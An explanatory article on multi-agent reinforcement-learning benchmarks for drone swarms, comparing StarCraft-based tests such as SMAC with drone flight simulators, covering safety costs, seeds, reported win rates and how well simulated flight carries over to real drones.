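# Reinforcement-learning benchmarks for drone swarms with safety constraints: what they measure

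## The tasks, the training and the scores

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to make higher scores more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several decision-makers at once in this way. One application is the drone swarm, a team of unmanned aerial vehicles that must divide up a job and keep clear of one another. Researchers usually train these teams in a simulator, where crashes do no damage.

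Researchers test whether a new training method beats an old one by running both on a benchmark, which is a fixed task with a fixed way of scoring. Some benchmarks are battles in the video game StarCraft, and the score is the share of battles the trained team wins. Others are simulated drone flights, where the score counts successes and collisions. In a constrained task, the simulator counts unsafe events separately, and the method must keep that count under a limit.

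### Four drones and four goals

In a small example task with made-up numbers, four drones start at random places in a square arena and must occupy four goals, one per goal, within 100 time steps. No two drones may come within half a metre of each other.

Each drone is an agent, meaning one decision-maker in the team. Its observation at each step consists of its own position and speed, the positions of the goals, and the position of any other drone within three metres. It then picks an action, which here means moving in one of four directions or hovering. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the drones have filled all four goals or after 100 steps.

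The task designer must also choose a reward. Suppose the team receives 10 points whenever a drone fills a free goal and loses 0.1 points at every step. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A team that fills all four goals by step 60 earns 40 − 6 = 34, while a team that fills only three in 100 steps earns 30 − 10 = 20. Many methods also discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, 10 points earned after 60 steps count as 10 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 5.5.

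This reward does not include the half-metre rule, so a team that breaks the rule to finish sooner earns more. The designer can fix this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for every near miss, or by recording near misses in a separate signal, called the cost. Four drones make six pairs, so two near misses can happen at the same time, and a designer who chooses a cost must also decide whether to count them once or twice.

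Training produces a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In current methods the policy is normally a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy over the whole history of what an agent has observed and done, because a single observation often leaves out something important. For example, a drone that has just lost sight of a teammate still has reason to fly carefully. Policies that use only the latest observation are fairly common in the literature, but Amato warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the whole history. Only the training algorithm uses the reward, so a drone in flight doesn't need it to act.

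There are too many possible policies to search through them all. In an example from Amato with four agents, four actions each, five possible observations and a history of ten steps, the number of joint policies has more than 23 million digits. Training methods therefore use samples of the team's play and shift the policies towards whatever worked well.

### Training together, flying apart

During training, the learning algorithm can use the exact position of every drone in the simulator, but in flight each drone has only its own sensors. Methods that exploit this difference are called centralised training with decentralised execution, and Amato describes them as the most common kind in the field.

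A central controller could instead choose the actions of all the drones at once, but it would need fast, reliable communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of drones. With five actions per drone, four drones have 625 joint actions and eight have 390,625. Alternatively, each drone could learn alone, from its own observations and the team's reward.

As far as Amato knows, nobody has formally defined centralised training with decentralised execution. He notes that people often apply the term to the Multi-Agent Transformer, which needs centralised execution because each agent's action depends on what the others observe and on what some of them have already chosen. Drones using such a method would depend on a radio link at every step, while drones with decentralised execution could fly on local sensors, so two methods scored on the same benchmark may not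 have solved the same problem.

### Why coordination is hard

Partial observation is one difficulty, because two drones that approach the same gap from opposite sides of a wall may each be flying safely by everything they can observe. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two drivers who cross an unprotected junction unaware of each other's cars, so that decisions that are safe individually are hazardous together.

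The other agents are also learning. Early in training, drone A may find that the north goal is nearly always free because drone B is still wandering about. Once B has learned to reach the north goal, A's experience is out of date. This problem, called non-stationarity, can keep agents that learn separately from ever settling on stable behaviour. Even if each drone's estimates are perfect, they may not be enough to coordinate the drones. If A and B are equally far from the north and east goals, sending A north and B east is as good as the reverse. Each drone's estimates are then equal for the two goals, and it cannot tell from them which plan the other is following. If both fly north, one trip is wasted and the two may collide.

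The four drones share their reward, so when one fills a goal, each receives the same 10 points, even if it contributed nothing. Working out which drones earned the points is called the credit-assignment problem.

Shared costs have the reverse problem, because they also penalise agents that did not contribute to a breach. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three robots carrying one payload towards an obstacle. One robot has to push sideways while the other two keep going forward, but an equal penalty on all three gives them conflicting corrections, and they end in deadlock. *SafeDiSTL* instead splits each increase in cost according to how strongly each agent's action affected the safety margin. In the drone task, suppose the worst breach of the half-metre rule deepens by 0.2 metres, and only two of the four drones influenced it, both equally. An equal split assigns every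 drone a cost of 0.2. The weighted split assigns 0.4 to each of the two involved and nothing to the others, so the team average is still 0.2.

Zheng and his co-authors report a rate of safe successes 1.6 to 5.1 times that of other constrained methods in payload transport, but only an 11.1 per cent improvement in a navigation task. The harm done by misplaced blame seems to depend a good deal on the task. Their method needs a simulator that makes it possible to calculate how a small change in an action alters everything that follows. Its weights measure only the size of an agent's influence, not whether the agent helped or did harm.

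### The methods that recur

The same few methods appear in almost every comparison. Independent learners each run an ordinary single-agent method and treat their teammates as part of the environment. In QMIX, each agent learns a value for each of its own actions. During training, QMIX combines these into a team value that can never fall when an individual value rises, so each agent's best choice is also the team's best. MADDPG trains policies for continuous actions, such as an amount of thrust, using a critic, a second network that rates the joint action from all the agents' information. The critic is used only in training, and the drones fly without it. MAPPO also trains each policy with a central critic, and it limits how far any single update can move the policy.

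Two further methods add a cost limit. MACPO updates the agents one after another and restricts each update so that the agent's estimated average cost stays within its limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted cost from the objective the policy is trained to maximise, and raises the weight while the cost is over the limit.

More central information does not always make a better team. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that an early form of independent learning did well in simple systems but struggled to converge in complex ones. But Amato finds that MAPPO and its independent counterpart (which in its standard form has all agents share one network) typically perform about equally on the standard benchmarks. He adds that, under mild assumptions, central and separate critics are equivalent in theory. QMIX also has a known weakness, because its way of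 combining values should fail when one agent's best action depends on what another does in the same step, as it does for the two drones with the north and east goals.

### Three meanings of "safe"

A claim that a method is safe may refer to training, testing or deployment, and evidence of safety in one is not evidence of safety in the others.

Safety during training means that the agents stay within the limits while they are still learning, which matters most when they learn on real hardware. Gu and colleagues prove that, under their idealised procedure, every successive joint policy keeps each agent's expected cost within its limit and the return never falls. The result covers the starting policy too, so training has to begin with a team that is already safe. Because the result limits only the expected cost, individual episodes can still exceed the limit. The procedure also requires comparing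 the old and new policies in every possible state, which Gu and colleagues concede can be intractable, so the versions that people run are approximations.

Sources differ on how much of the guarantee holds. Gu and colleagues claim it for both of their methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a theoretical guarantee for MACPO but no guarantee of hard constraints for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Amato similarly writes that MAPPO-Lagrangian only approaches the limit over a number of updates. The more cautious reading is better, because a penalty weight that rises after the cost exceeds the limit cannot prevent that excess.

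Researchers measure safety at test time on the finished policy. They stop the learning, let the team fly a set of evaluation episodes and count the safety violations. A team that crashed ten thousand times in training can still get a perfect score. The training and test counts may also describe different behaviour, because a method such as MADDPG adds random noise to the actions during training to explore, while the policy it is meant to improve has no noise. Some systems also include a safety filter, which replaces an agent's chosen action when a check marks it as unsafe. If the filter stays on during the test, the score measures the policy and the filter together.

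Deployed drones have to stay safe despite gusts, late sensor readings and weak batteries. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim of the field as good performance within safety constraints "during training and deployment". One of its examples is a drone that must stay inside an altitude corridor at every moment, because leaving it even once can mean hitting the ground or breaking airspace rules. A benchmark that runs in a simulator can provide only indirect evidence of safety after deployment, and the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the simulated flight resembles real flight. Similarly, the mathematical guarantees of the control-theory methods that Amato surveys, which keep a system inside a set of safe states, depend on a known model of how the system moves.

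### What a seed fixes

Training involves many random choices. The network starts with random weights, the drones start in random places, the agents try random actions to explore, and some methods learn from a random sample of past episodes. A seed is the number that sets the random-number generator at the start of a training run, which fixes these choices. The same code with the same seed should repeat the same run, although parallel arithmetic on graphics processors can prevent this. A different seed may produce a different policy, sometimes a much worse one.

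Different seeds can produce different team behavior because the agents learn from data they generate themselves. Suppose that under one seed drone 1 finds the north goal by chance in the first few episodes. The update makes it fly north more often, and the other three find that goal occupied and learn to go elsewhere. The team settles into a convention in which each drone always flies to its own goal, wherever it starts. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such conventions, and a different seed may lead to any of them. All 24 are worse than a flexible rule that sends drones to nearby goals, because the flights are longer and the paths cross more. A team can still get stuck in one because a single drone that abandons the convention usually finds a teammate in its way. Another seed may lead to the flexible rule, or to a team that fills three goals and never learns to fill the fourth.

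Theory does little to rule this out. Amato knows of no MARL algorithm guaranteed to reach the best joint policy when agents have only partial observations; the existing guarantees are for local optima, policies that no small change would improve. Running a thousand evaluation episodes on one trained team therefore measures that team's performance well, but doesn't show how a team trained with the same code and another seed would perform.

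### Four views of what to score

Researchers who agree on all of this can still disagree about what a benchmark should count. Some would score StarCraft battles, because a team can hardly win the difficult ones without coordinating. Others would score drone tasks, because a real drone team will have to deal with flight, sensing and collisions. A third group would limit average cost and keep it separate from the reward, so that a team cannot make up for near misses with speed. The strictest would count every violation, because average cost can stay within its limit even when there is a crash.

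## The case for StarCraft battles as a test of cooperation

The case for scoring StarCraft battles rests largely on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of such battles. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* because most papers on cooperative learning tested their methods on one-off toy problems, some of them tuned to the method. Research on single agents already had shared tasks, such as Atari games and simulated robot bodies, and the designers credit these with much of its progress. They also argue that cooperative tasks are easier to score than competitive ones, where a score depends on the opponents. Every team in SMAC fights the same scripted enemy.

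SMAC's designers had real machines in mind, including autonomous drones and self-driving cars, and adapted the game to resemble them more closely. A human StarCraft player runs an economy and commands a whole army. SMAC drops the economy, keeps only the fighting (players call this micromanagement), and makes each unit a separate agent that acts on what it can observe around itself.

### One battle

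On the map 5m_vs_6m, five marines (infantry with guns) fight six enemy marines. The game's built-in program controls the enemy with hand-written rules at the "very difficult" setting, and orders an attack as soon as the episode starts.

Each agent sees only what is within a distance of nine. For every unit in that range, friend or enemy, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type. A teammate outside the range is missing from the observation, so the agent cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. The learning algorithm may use the state of the whole map, but only during training.

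The agent can move north, south, east or west, stop, or attack one particular enemy. It can only attack within a distance of six, so it has to move closer before it can shoot an enemy at distance eight. A living marine on this map has up to eleven actions, which gives the five of them as many as 161,051 joint actions. In the ordinary game, an idle unit under attack shoots back without orders. Samvelyan and colleagues switched this response off for the trained units and left it on for the enemy, so the trained team has to learn to return fire.

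The episode ends when one side loses all its units or time runs out. d4marl's software documentation page, *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)*, lists a limit of 70 steps for this map and 400 for the longest ones. A timeout counts as a defeat in the team's win rate, so a team can't protect its record by running away until time runs out.

### Training on one number, scoring on another

At each step, the team earns points equal to the damage it deals to the enemy, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning the battle. SMAC rescales these points so that a team can earn at most about 20 in an episode.

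Suppose each of the six enemy marines has 45 points of health. A team can then earn at most 530 points before rescaling: 270 for damage, 60 for kills and 200 for the win. A team that kills five enemies, takes 20 points of health off the sixth and then dies earns 245 points for damage and 50 for kills, or 295 in all. After rescaling, its return is about 11.1 out of 20, but the battle counts as a loss in its win rate.

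Researchers accept this mismatch because an untrained team acts almost at random and hardly ever wins a difficult battle, so a reward for victory alone would give it very little to learn from. SMAC does offer such a reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but Samvelyan and colleagues encourage everyone to use the default reward so that comparisons are fair. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares methods under both the default reward and a sparser one, in which the agents receive a signal only when the battle ends or a unit on either side dies.

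According to *UneVEn* (2020), SMAC's default reward function deducts no points when an ally takes damage or dies. The reward formula in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has no term for allied losses either. Apart from discounting, a team that wins with one marine left earns as much as a team that wins with all five. Losses still hurt the team indirectly because dead marines cannot shoot, but the default is an odd choice for an operator who pays for every lost drone.

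SMAC has an optional setting that subtracts points for allied damage and deaths, with an adjustable weight. At a weight of 1, allied losses count as much as enemy losses. *UneVEn* compares the default with the optional setting at weights of 0 and 0.5, and finds little difference in performance on most maps. On some maps the optional setting did better, even at a weight of 0, so the penalty for allied losses cannot fully explain the improvement. *UneVEn* suggests that the default does worse on these maps because it can reward the team when an enemy's shield recovers.

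### What the maps demand

SMAC has 14 maps. On the symmetric ones, both armies have the same units. For example, 3s5z gives each side three stalkers, which shoot, and five zealots, which fight at close range. Some units are especially effective against others, and the agents have to learn which, and protect the teammates most at risk. On the asymmetric maps, the enemy has the larger army. On MMM2, nine fighters and a medivac (a flying unit that heals) face eleven fighters and a medivac.

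A team that is outnumbered has to choose its targets well. Suppose again that each enemy on 5m_vs_6m has 45 points of health and each shot removes 6, so a kill takes eight shots. If the five marines each shoot at a different enemy, after seven rounds they have fired 35 shots and all six enemies are still alive. Well-coordinated marines could have killed four with the same 35 shots by concentrating them on fewer enemies, a tactic players call focus fire. The marines also have to avoid wasting shots on an enemy that is about to die. After all five shoot the same enemy once, three more shots will kill it, so the other two marines should aim at the next one. Each marine has to make that choice without knowing what its teammates will do in the same step.

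Each of the remaining maps requires a particular tactic. On 3s_vs_5z, three stalkers meet five zealots, which beat them at close range. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the stalkers can win only by kiting, which means retreating while shooting so that the zealots keep chasing and rarely land a blow. They have to keep this up for at least 100 steps, so the reward for starting it comes late. To learn kiting well, QMIX agents needed a network that carries information from step to step, which they did not need on 3s5z. On corridor, six zealots face 24 zerglings, which are small and fast, and have to block a narrow passage together so that the zerglings cannot surround them.

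Samvelyan and colleagues checked that the maps need more than the simplest tactic by writing a script that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy until that enemy dies, then against the next nearest. The script ignores the limit on sight, which gives it an advantage over the trained agents, but it still scored 0 per cent on nine of the 14 maps. Plain focus fire is therefore not enough on those maps. The result is weaker evidence that the maps require agents to respond to one another, since a fixed battle may also reward memorised moves. A later version, SMACv2, draws the unit types at random for that reason.

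### Running the test

Samvelyan and colleagues pause training every 10,000 steps to play 32 test episodes, in which every agent always takes the action it rates highest. The test win rate is the share of these episodes won, so a single battle changes it by about three percentage points. They repeat the training with five seeds and plot the median win rate, with a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. One run took 8 to 16 hours on a single graphics card. At that speed, testing one method on all 14 maps with five seeds takes 560 to 1,120 hours, which helps to explain why researchers rarely use many more seeds.

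They recommend the median because one unusual run can distort a mean, but a user may need to know about that run. If five runs end with win rates of 90, 88, 85, 80 and 0 per cent, the median is 85 and the mean is 68.6. The usual band would span 80 to 88, so the plot would not show the failed run. Anyone who plans to train a team once and rely on it should want to see that run, and the simplest remedy is to report all five numbers.

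Later papers vary in how they test and report results. *State-based Episodic Memory for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Li, 2021) follows the original procedure of running 32 episodes every 10,000 steps and reporting the median. *UneVEn* uses 20 episodes every 30,000 steps. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of five seeds. The game has also changed, and results from different versions of StarCraft II are not always comparable, according to the notes to the official code, WhiRL's *SMAC*.

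### The first ranking and what came after

The original comparison tested QMIX against three other main methods. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent learns its action values alone, while value decomposition networks (VDN) add the agents' values. COMA trains the policies with a central critic that estimates how much each agent's action contributed to the result. The table gives the win rates that Samvelyan and colleagues reported, in per cent. For the trained methods, each figure is the highest median among about 25 tests in the last 250,000 training steps, so these figures somewhat overstate performance.

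| Map | Trained team v enemy | IQL | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 stalkers v 1 spine crawler | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2s3z | 2 stalkers, 3 zealots v the same | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3s5z | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots v the same | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 1c3s5z | 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots v the same | 21 | 31 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 marines v 11 | 34 | 7 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
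| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 colossi v 64 zerglings | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 zerglings, 4 banelings v the same | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 marines v 6 | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 stalkers v 5 zealots | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots v 3 stalkers, 6 zealots | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 hydralisks v 8 zealots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
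| 27m_vs_30m | 27 marines v 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| MMM2 | 1 medivac, 2 marauders, 7 marines v 1, 3 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| corridor | 6 zealots v 24 zerglings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Averaged over the 14 maps, QMIX wins 65 per cent of battles, VDN 53, IQL 31 and COMA 18, slightly below the script's 19. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found QMIX's advantage especially large on the harder maps and on those with mixed unit types. But on bane_vs_bane the independent learners did best, and on three of the hardest maps no method won more than 3 per cent. Samvelyan and colleagues suspected that on many of the hardest maps the teams did not explore enough to find a winning tactic.

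This ranking no longer holds. Samvelyan and colleagues took COMA's low scores as a sign that methods like QMIX, which learn action values from stored episodes, need less experience than methods like COMA, which adjust the policy directly from fresh play. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which MAPPO is based on, also learns from fresh play. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained each agent with PPO and only a local value estimate. With little tuning, this independent PPO did as well as or better than the leading joint methods on SMAC. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) then reported final performance competitive with methods that reuse stored episodes on four cooperative benchmarks, including SMAC. It suggests that researchers had neglected PPO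 partly because the usual single-agent tuning often works badly for teams. COMA's poor results probably came from COMA itself or its settings, and should not have counted against all methods that learn from fresh play. The original claim about experience may still be partly right, because a method can match another's final performance and still need more experience to reach it.

The correction is a good argument for a shared benchmark, because it would have been much harder to make if every group had used its own toy problem. But the success of independent PPO casts some doubt on the claim that SMAC is a demanding test of coordination, since agents that estimate values separately can apparently do as well as agents trained with a joint value. It doesn't refute the claim, because independently trained marines still practise together and can learn to focus fire as closely as any others. Schroeder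 de Witt and colleagues suggest that independent PPO may do well because it copes with some of the instability that arises when teammates are learning too.

### Current use, SMAX and drones

Researchers still use SMAC. Lee and colleagues test their 2026 method on six of its maps, but none of the five that Samvelyan and colleagues called super hard. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses SMAC to study teams in which the learning method controls only some of the agents and the number and behaviour of the others can vary.

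Some researchers have moved to SMAX, a faster battle task modelled on SMAC. It was introduced in *JaxMARL* (2023), a library of tasks and training methods written in JAX, a programming tool for fast computation on graphics processors. The library runs many copies of a task in parallel, so training with extra seeds takes much less time. SMAX has its own rules, so a win rate on it is not a SMAC score. The rewards also differ. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) describes the SMAX default as points for damage, as a share of enemy health, plus a bonus that depends on who wins, with no separate bonus for kills. It compares this default with a version that rewards kills instead of damage and one that rewards only the final result.

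Drone researchers have good reasons to use these battles. A drone with short-range sensors and no radio link faces much the same decision problem as a marine with a sight range of nine, and a swarm may mix types of aircraft, as a StarCraft team may mix types of unit. Researchers can compare a new method with existing baselines and easily test what happens when a team loses members. Lee and colleagues disable one or two randomly chosen units. On the map 8m, where eight marines fight eight, their method won 88.4 per cent of battles on average with one marine missing. Their funding includes one grant for autonomous drones and another for the control of large swarms, but their experiments contain no drones. A StarCraft agent can move in only four directions, so these battles can test how a team chooses its targets and positions, but not how well it flies.

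## The case for drone simulators as the test

Researchers who test on simulated flight argue, mostly on the basis of physics, that a drone team can fail in ways that a StarCraft army cannot. Huang, Zhang and Huang (2022) write in *Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Credit Assignment* that StarCraft II and two other common test environments cannot closely mimic drone swarm behavior.

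### What flight adds

StarCraft marines stop almost as soon as they are ordered to and lose no health when they bump into each other, whereas a drone has momentum and can brake only by tilting and pushing against its motion. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (Tayal, 2026) describes a 250-gram racing drone that can fly at 100 kilometres per hour and produce thrust of four times its weight. Braking from that speed as hard as possible without losing height, it would need about ten metres to stop, ignoring air resistance and the time it takes to tilt. If its sensors reached only three metres, as in the four-drone example, it could not brake in time to avoid an obstacle.

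Thrust is also limited, and the same rotors have to hold the drone up and move it sideways. The Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone that many laboratories use, can produce thrust of 2.25 times its weight. If it tilts by more than about 64 degrees to dodge a teammate, it loses height even at full power.

Drones also disturb each other without touching. The air that one drone pushes down, called downwash, pushes down any drone below it. Tayal calculates this force as

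F = 2267.18 × (r / 4z)² × exp(−½ (d / b)²), with b = 0.16z − 0.11,

where r is the propeller radius, z the vertical gap and d the sideways distance, all in metres, and F is in newtons. For a 27-gram Crazyflie one metre directly below another, F is about 0.077 newtons, or 29 per cent of its weight. Ten centimetres to the side, the force is only about 4 per cent of its weight. These two drones comply with the half-metre rule of the four-drone example, yet the lower one may suddenly drop, so a rule about distance alone misses this danger. The formula has its own limits. The term b, which sets the width of the column of air, shrinks to zero at a gap of about 0.69 metres. A real column of air doesn't vanish there, so the formula is doubtful for drones stacked that closely.

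Sensors also differ. A marine receives information from every direction within its range, but a drone with one camera cannot see most of its surroundings. *Vision-based Distributed Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives each drone a single forward-facing camera and therefore does not allow it to fly backwards.

### Four levels of realism

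Simulators differ in how much of this physics they reproduce. In the simplest ones, drones are points that move on a plane. The policy usually chooses only a change of heading, and the speed stays constant. The only unsafe event is two points coming too close. No drone can run out of thrust, flip over or push another one down. Huang, Zhang and Huang built MACAEnv, a simulator of this kind, because they found StarCraft unrealistic. Its drones can at least collide, but most of the physical argument against StarCraft also applies to it.

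At the next level, the policy chooses a velocity, and the simulator determines how the drone reaches it. One control mode in GzDRL, a recent drone simulator, sets the velocity instantly, which removes momentum. In MuJoCo-Drones-Gym, a conventional controller turns the requested velocity into motor speeds, so the drone needs time to respond. Of the two, only this setup can show a drone braking too late. *Crazyflow* (Schuck, Rath and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of simulators that treat the drone as a point with a chosen acceleration. Such simulators assume that a real controller can deliver that acceleration, so they leave out part of the difficulty of moving to real drones.

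A rigid-body model gives the drone a mass, an orientation and separate rotors. The policy may set the thrust or speed of each rotor directly, and the simulator can then show drones tipping over, falling, hitting the ground or reaching the limit of their motors. In Tayal's hover task, for example, an episode ends if the drone goes below the ground, rises above three metres or tilts by more than 90 degrees. Simulating downwash requires a formula in addition to the rigid-body model.

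The most detailed simulators add cameras and flight-control software. Researchers use several for drones, including AirSim, which runs on a game engine, and Gazebo, a standard robotics tool. The action may be anything from a destination to a rotor speed. These simulators can also reproduce sensing and timing failures, such as a teammate hidden behind a wall or a command that arrives late. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) measured such delays when the policy and Gazebo exchanged messages through ROS 2, a common messaging system in robotics. The number of physics steps between an observation and the resulting action varied from one decision to the next. A drone flying at 2 metres per second travels 10 centimetres during a 50-millisecond delay.

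### The main packages

gym-pybullet-drones is the most widely adopted of the lightweight drone simulators, according to Tayal. It models Crazyflies as rigid bodies and includes drag, downwash and the extra lift close to the ground. Tayal lists two kinds of task for it, hovering with one drone and hovering with several, and no separate safety cost. OmniDrones runs on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim and uses a graphics processor to simulate many copies of a task with several drones. It can simulate contact sensors, which detect a collision, but a researcher still has to decide what each contact should cost. QuadSwarm also aims at training teams, and Schuck and colleagues attribute its speed to physics code written specially for drones.

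Tayal designed MuJoCo-Drones-Gym as a successor to gym-pybullet-drones, with a newer physics engine and seven tasks, three of which have more than one drone by default. In the multi-drone hover task, two drones start side by side and each has to rise to its own height above its starting point. Their paths don't need to cross, so the task hardly tests coordination. The package's template for multi-agent training uses the same task with three drones. The formation task is more demanding, because three drones lose reward when the distances between them are wrong.

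None of the seven tasks has a safety cost separate from the reward. In the hover task, a crash subtracts 100 points, and the drone earns up to 0.5 points for each step it spends at the target. At the package's usual 48 decisions per second, about four seconds of perfect hovering make up for a crash. The tasks also leave downwash off by default. The fast version for graphics processors omits aerodynamic effects altogether and does not yet support tasks with more than one drone.

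Crazyflow was designed for accuracy and speed. It simulates the individual rotors and a copy of the Crazyflie's onboard controller, and it can run thousands of swarms with thousands of drones in each. Schuck and colleagues report a peak of about 900 million steps per second on a consumer graphics card. Crazyflow gains part of this speed by skipping a calculation that general-purpose simulators use to work out contact forces, among other things. It therefore seems better suited to studying flight than what happens in a collision.

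GzDRL connects the training program directly to Gazebo, without the messages that cause variable delays. It offers control at every level from velocity to rotor speed, and its example scenes include drone racing and several drones carrying a payload together. It records contacts but does not define a safety cost. Haridevan and colleagues trained a hovering drone five times with the same seed and got identical networks. With five different seeds, the final return averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27. Since the simulator gave identical results for the same seed, that spread must come from the training.

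### Speed with 2 to 20 drones

Haridevan and colleagues compared four simulators with 2, 5, 10 and 20 drones, running 32 copies of the task in parallel. The table gives the average number of environment steps per second on a workstation, where one step moves every drone in one copy of the task. Aerial Gym is another simulator for NVIDIA graphics processors.

| Simulator | 2 drones | 5 drones | 10 drones | 20 drones |
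|---|---|---|---|---|
| GzDRL | 35,520 | 17,820 | 8,100 | 3,180 |
| gym-pybullet-drones | 13,890 | 10,230 | 6,650 | 2,690 |
| Aerial Gym | 7,150 | 7,070 | 6,620 | 5,530 |
| OmniDrones | 4,240 | 4,190 | 4,150 | 4,100 |

GzDRL is five times as fast as Aerial Gym with two drones, but slower with 20. It runs on the main processor, where each extra drone adds work, and it loses about 91 per cent of its speed between 2 and 20 drones. Aerial Gym loses 23 per cent and OmniDrones 3 per cent, because they run on a graphics processor, which can update many drones at once. On a laptop with five drones, Aerial Gym was already faster than GzDRL.

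The test probably understates how fast graphics processors can be, since 32 copies leave most of their capacity unused. In Crazyflow, the graphics processor was faster than the main processor only above about a thousand copies. Schuck and colleagues' figure of 900 million steps comes from such a massively parallel run, so it cannot go into the same table.

Even the slower speeds are fast enough for many studies. At 3,180 steps per second, GzDRL takes about 26 minutes to simulate five million steps with 20 drones, plus learning time. Researchers who use these packages have less excuse for testing only a few seeds than those who trained on SMAC, where a single run took hours.

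### From the simulator to real drones

A drone simulator is a better test than StarCraft only if its flight resembles real flight. Schuck and colleagues checked this by flying a Crazyflie along the same paths in simulation and in reality, with the same conventional controller, and measuring the distance between the two flights. On a slow circle (nine seconds per lap), the typical error was 18 millimetres for Crazyflow and 47 for gym-pybullet-drones. On a fast circle (3.5 seconds per lap), the errors rose to 60 and 122 millimetres. Over four paths, with five runs on each, Crazyflow's error was 46 to 61 per cent smaller than that of gym-pybullet-drones. Because the errors rose with speed, a simulator that is accurate in gentle flight may be much less accurate in a benchmark where drones dodge each other.

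Learned policies have also worked on real drones. Schuck and colleagues threw a drone into the air, spent 0.37 seconds training a policy to stabilise it, and used the policy to recover the drone before it hit the ground. Haridevan and colleagues trained a policy in GzDRL to follow a path and flew it on a larger drone nine times without further training. There were no safety events, and the drone was on average 20 centimetres from its intended position. It flew slowly, with peak speeds of around 0.7 metres per second, and the error exceeded roughly 50 centimetres about 5 per cent of the time. In a team, an error of that size could use up the whole margin of a half-metre rule.

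These flights show how well a simulator predicts the path of one drone, but they cannot confirm the downwash formula, because that takes at least two drones. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for teams in *LEARN*. They trained one policy in simulation, copied it to six Crazyflies and flew them among obstacles, indoors and outdoors, without retraining. The policy set the thrust of each rotor and ran on the drones' small onboard processors. The drones reached 2 metres per second and stayed, on average, within ten centimetres of their intended positions. Each drone received the positions and speeds of its two nearest neighbours by radio, so the result doesn't extend to teams without a radio link. The largest team, with 24 drones, flew only in simulation.

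### Environments built for one paper

Many papers on drone teams use a small environment written for their specific problem, or custom scenes built in a general simulator such as AirSim, instead of any of these packages.

MACAEnv is a square 300 metres on each side. Two to four drones cross it at 5 metres per second while one or two obstacles fly towards them. The drones detect only what is within 50 metres. An episode ends when a collision occurs or the obstacles have passed. In the main comparison, a collision means coming within 20 metres of an obstacle or 5 metres of a teammate. The failure rate therefore counts breaches of a safe distance, most of which would not be crashes in real flight.

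In the hardest test, with four drones and two obstacles, Huang and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each method. Their own method, MACA, failed in 2 per cent of them. A method that divides credit by Shapley values from game theory failed in 7 per cent, COMA in 14 per cent, and E²Coop, an older planning method without learning, in 21 per cent. Huang and colleagues claim in their abstract that MACA reduces failures by 90 per cent compared with E²Coop in all test scenarios, but this holds only for the four-drone test, because E²Coop never failed with two or three drones.

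MACA also owes much of its low failure rate to a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe heading with a similar one that keeps the required distance. Without the filter, MACA failed in 12 per cent of episodes, slightly more often than the Shapley method did, although 100 episodes are too few to tell whether the difference is real. The other learned methods apparently flew without a filter, so the comparison doesn't show that MACA learned a safer policy.

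Huang and colleagues trained MACA without a collision penalty, because a collision ends the episode and the team loses the rewards it would have earned later. This works in MACAEnv, where a drone on course earns positive reward at every step. In a task that deducts points at every step, as the four-drone example does, ending the episode at a collision could reward a struggling team for crashing early.

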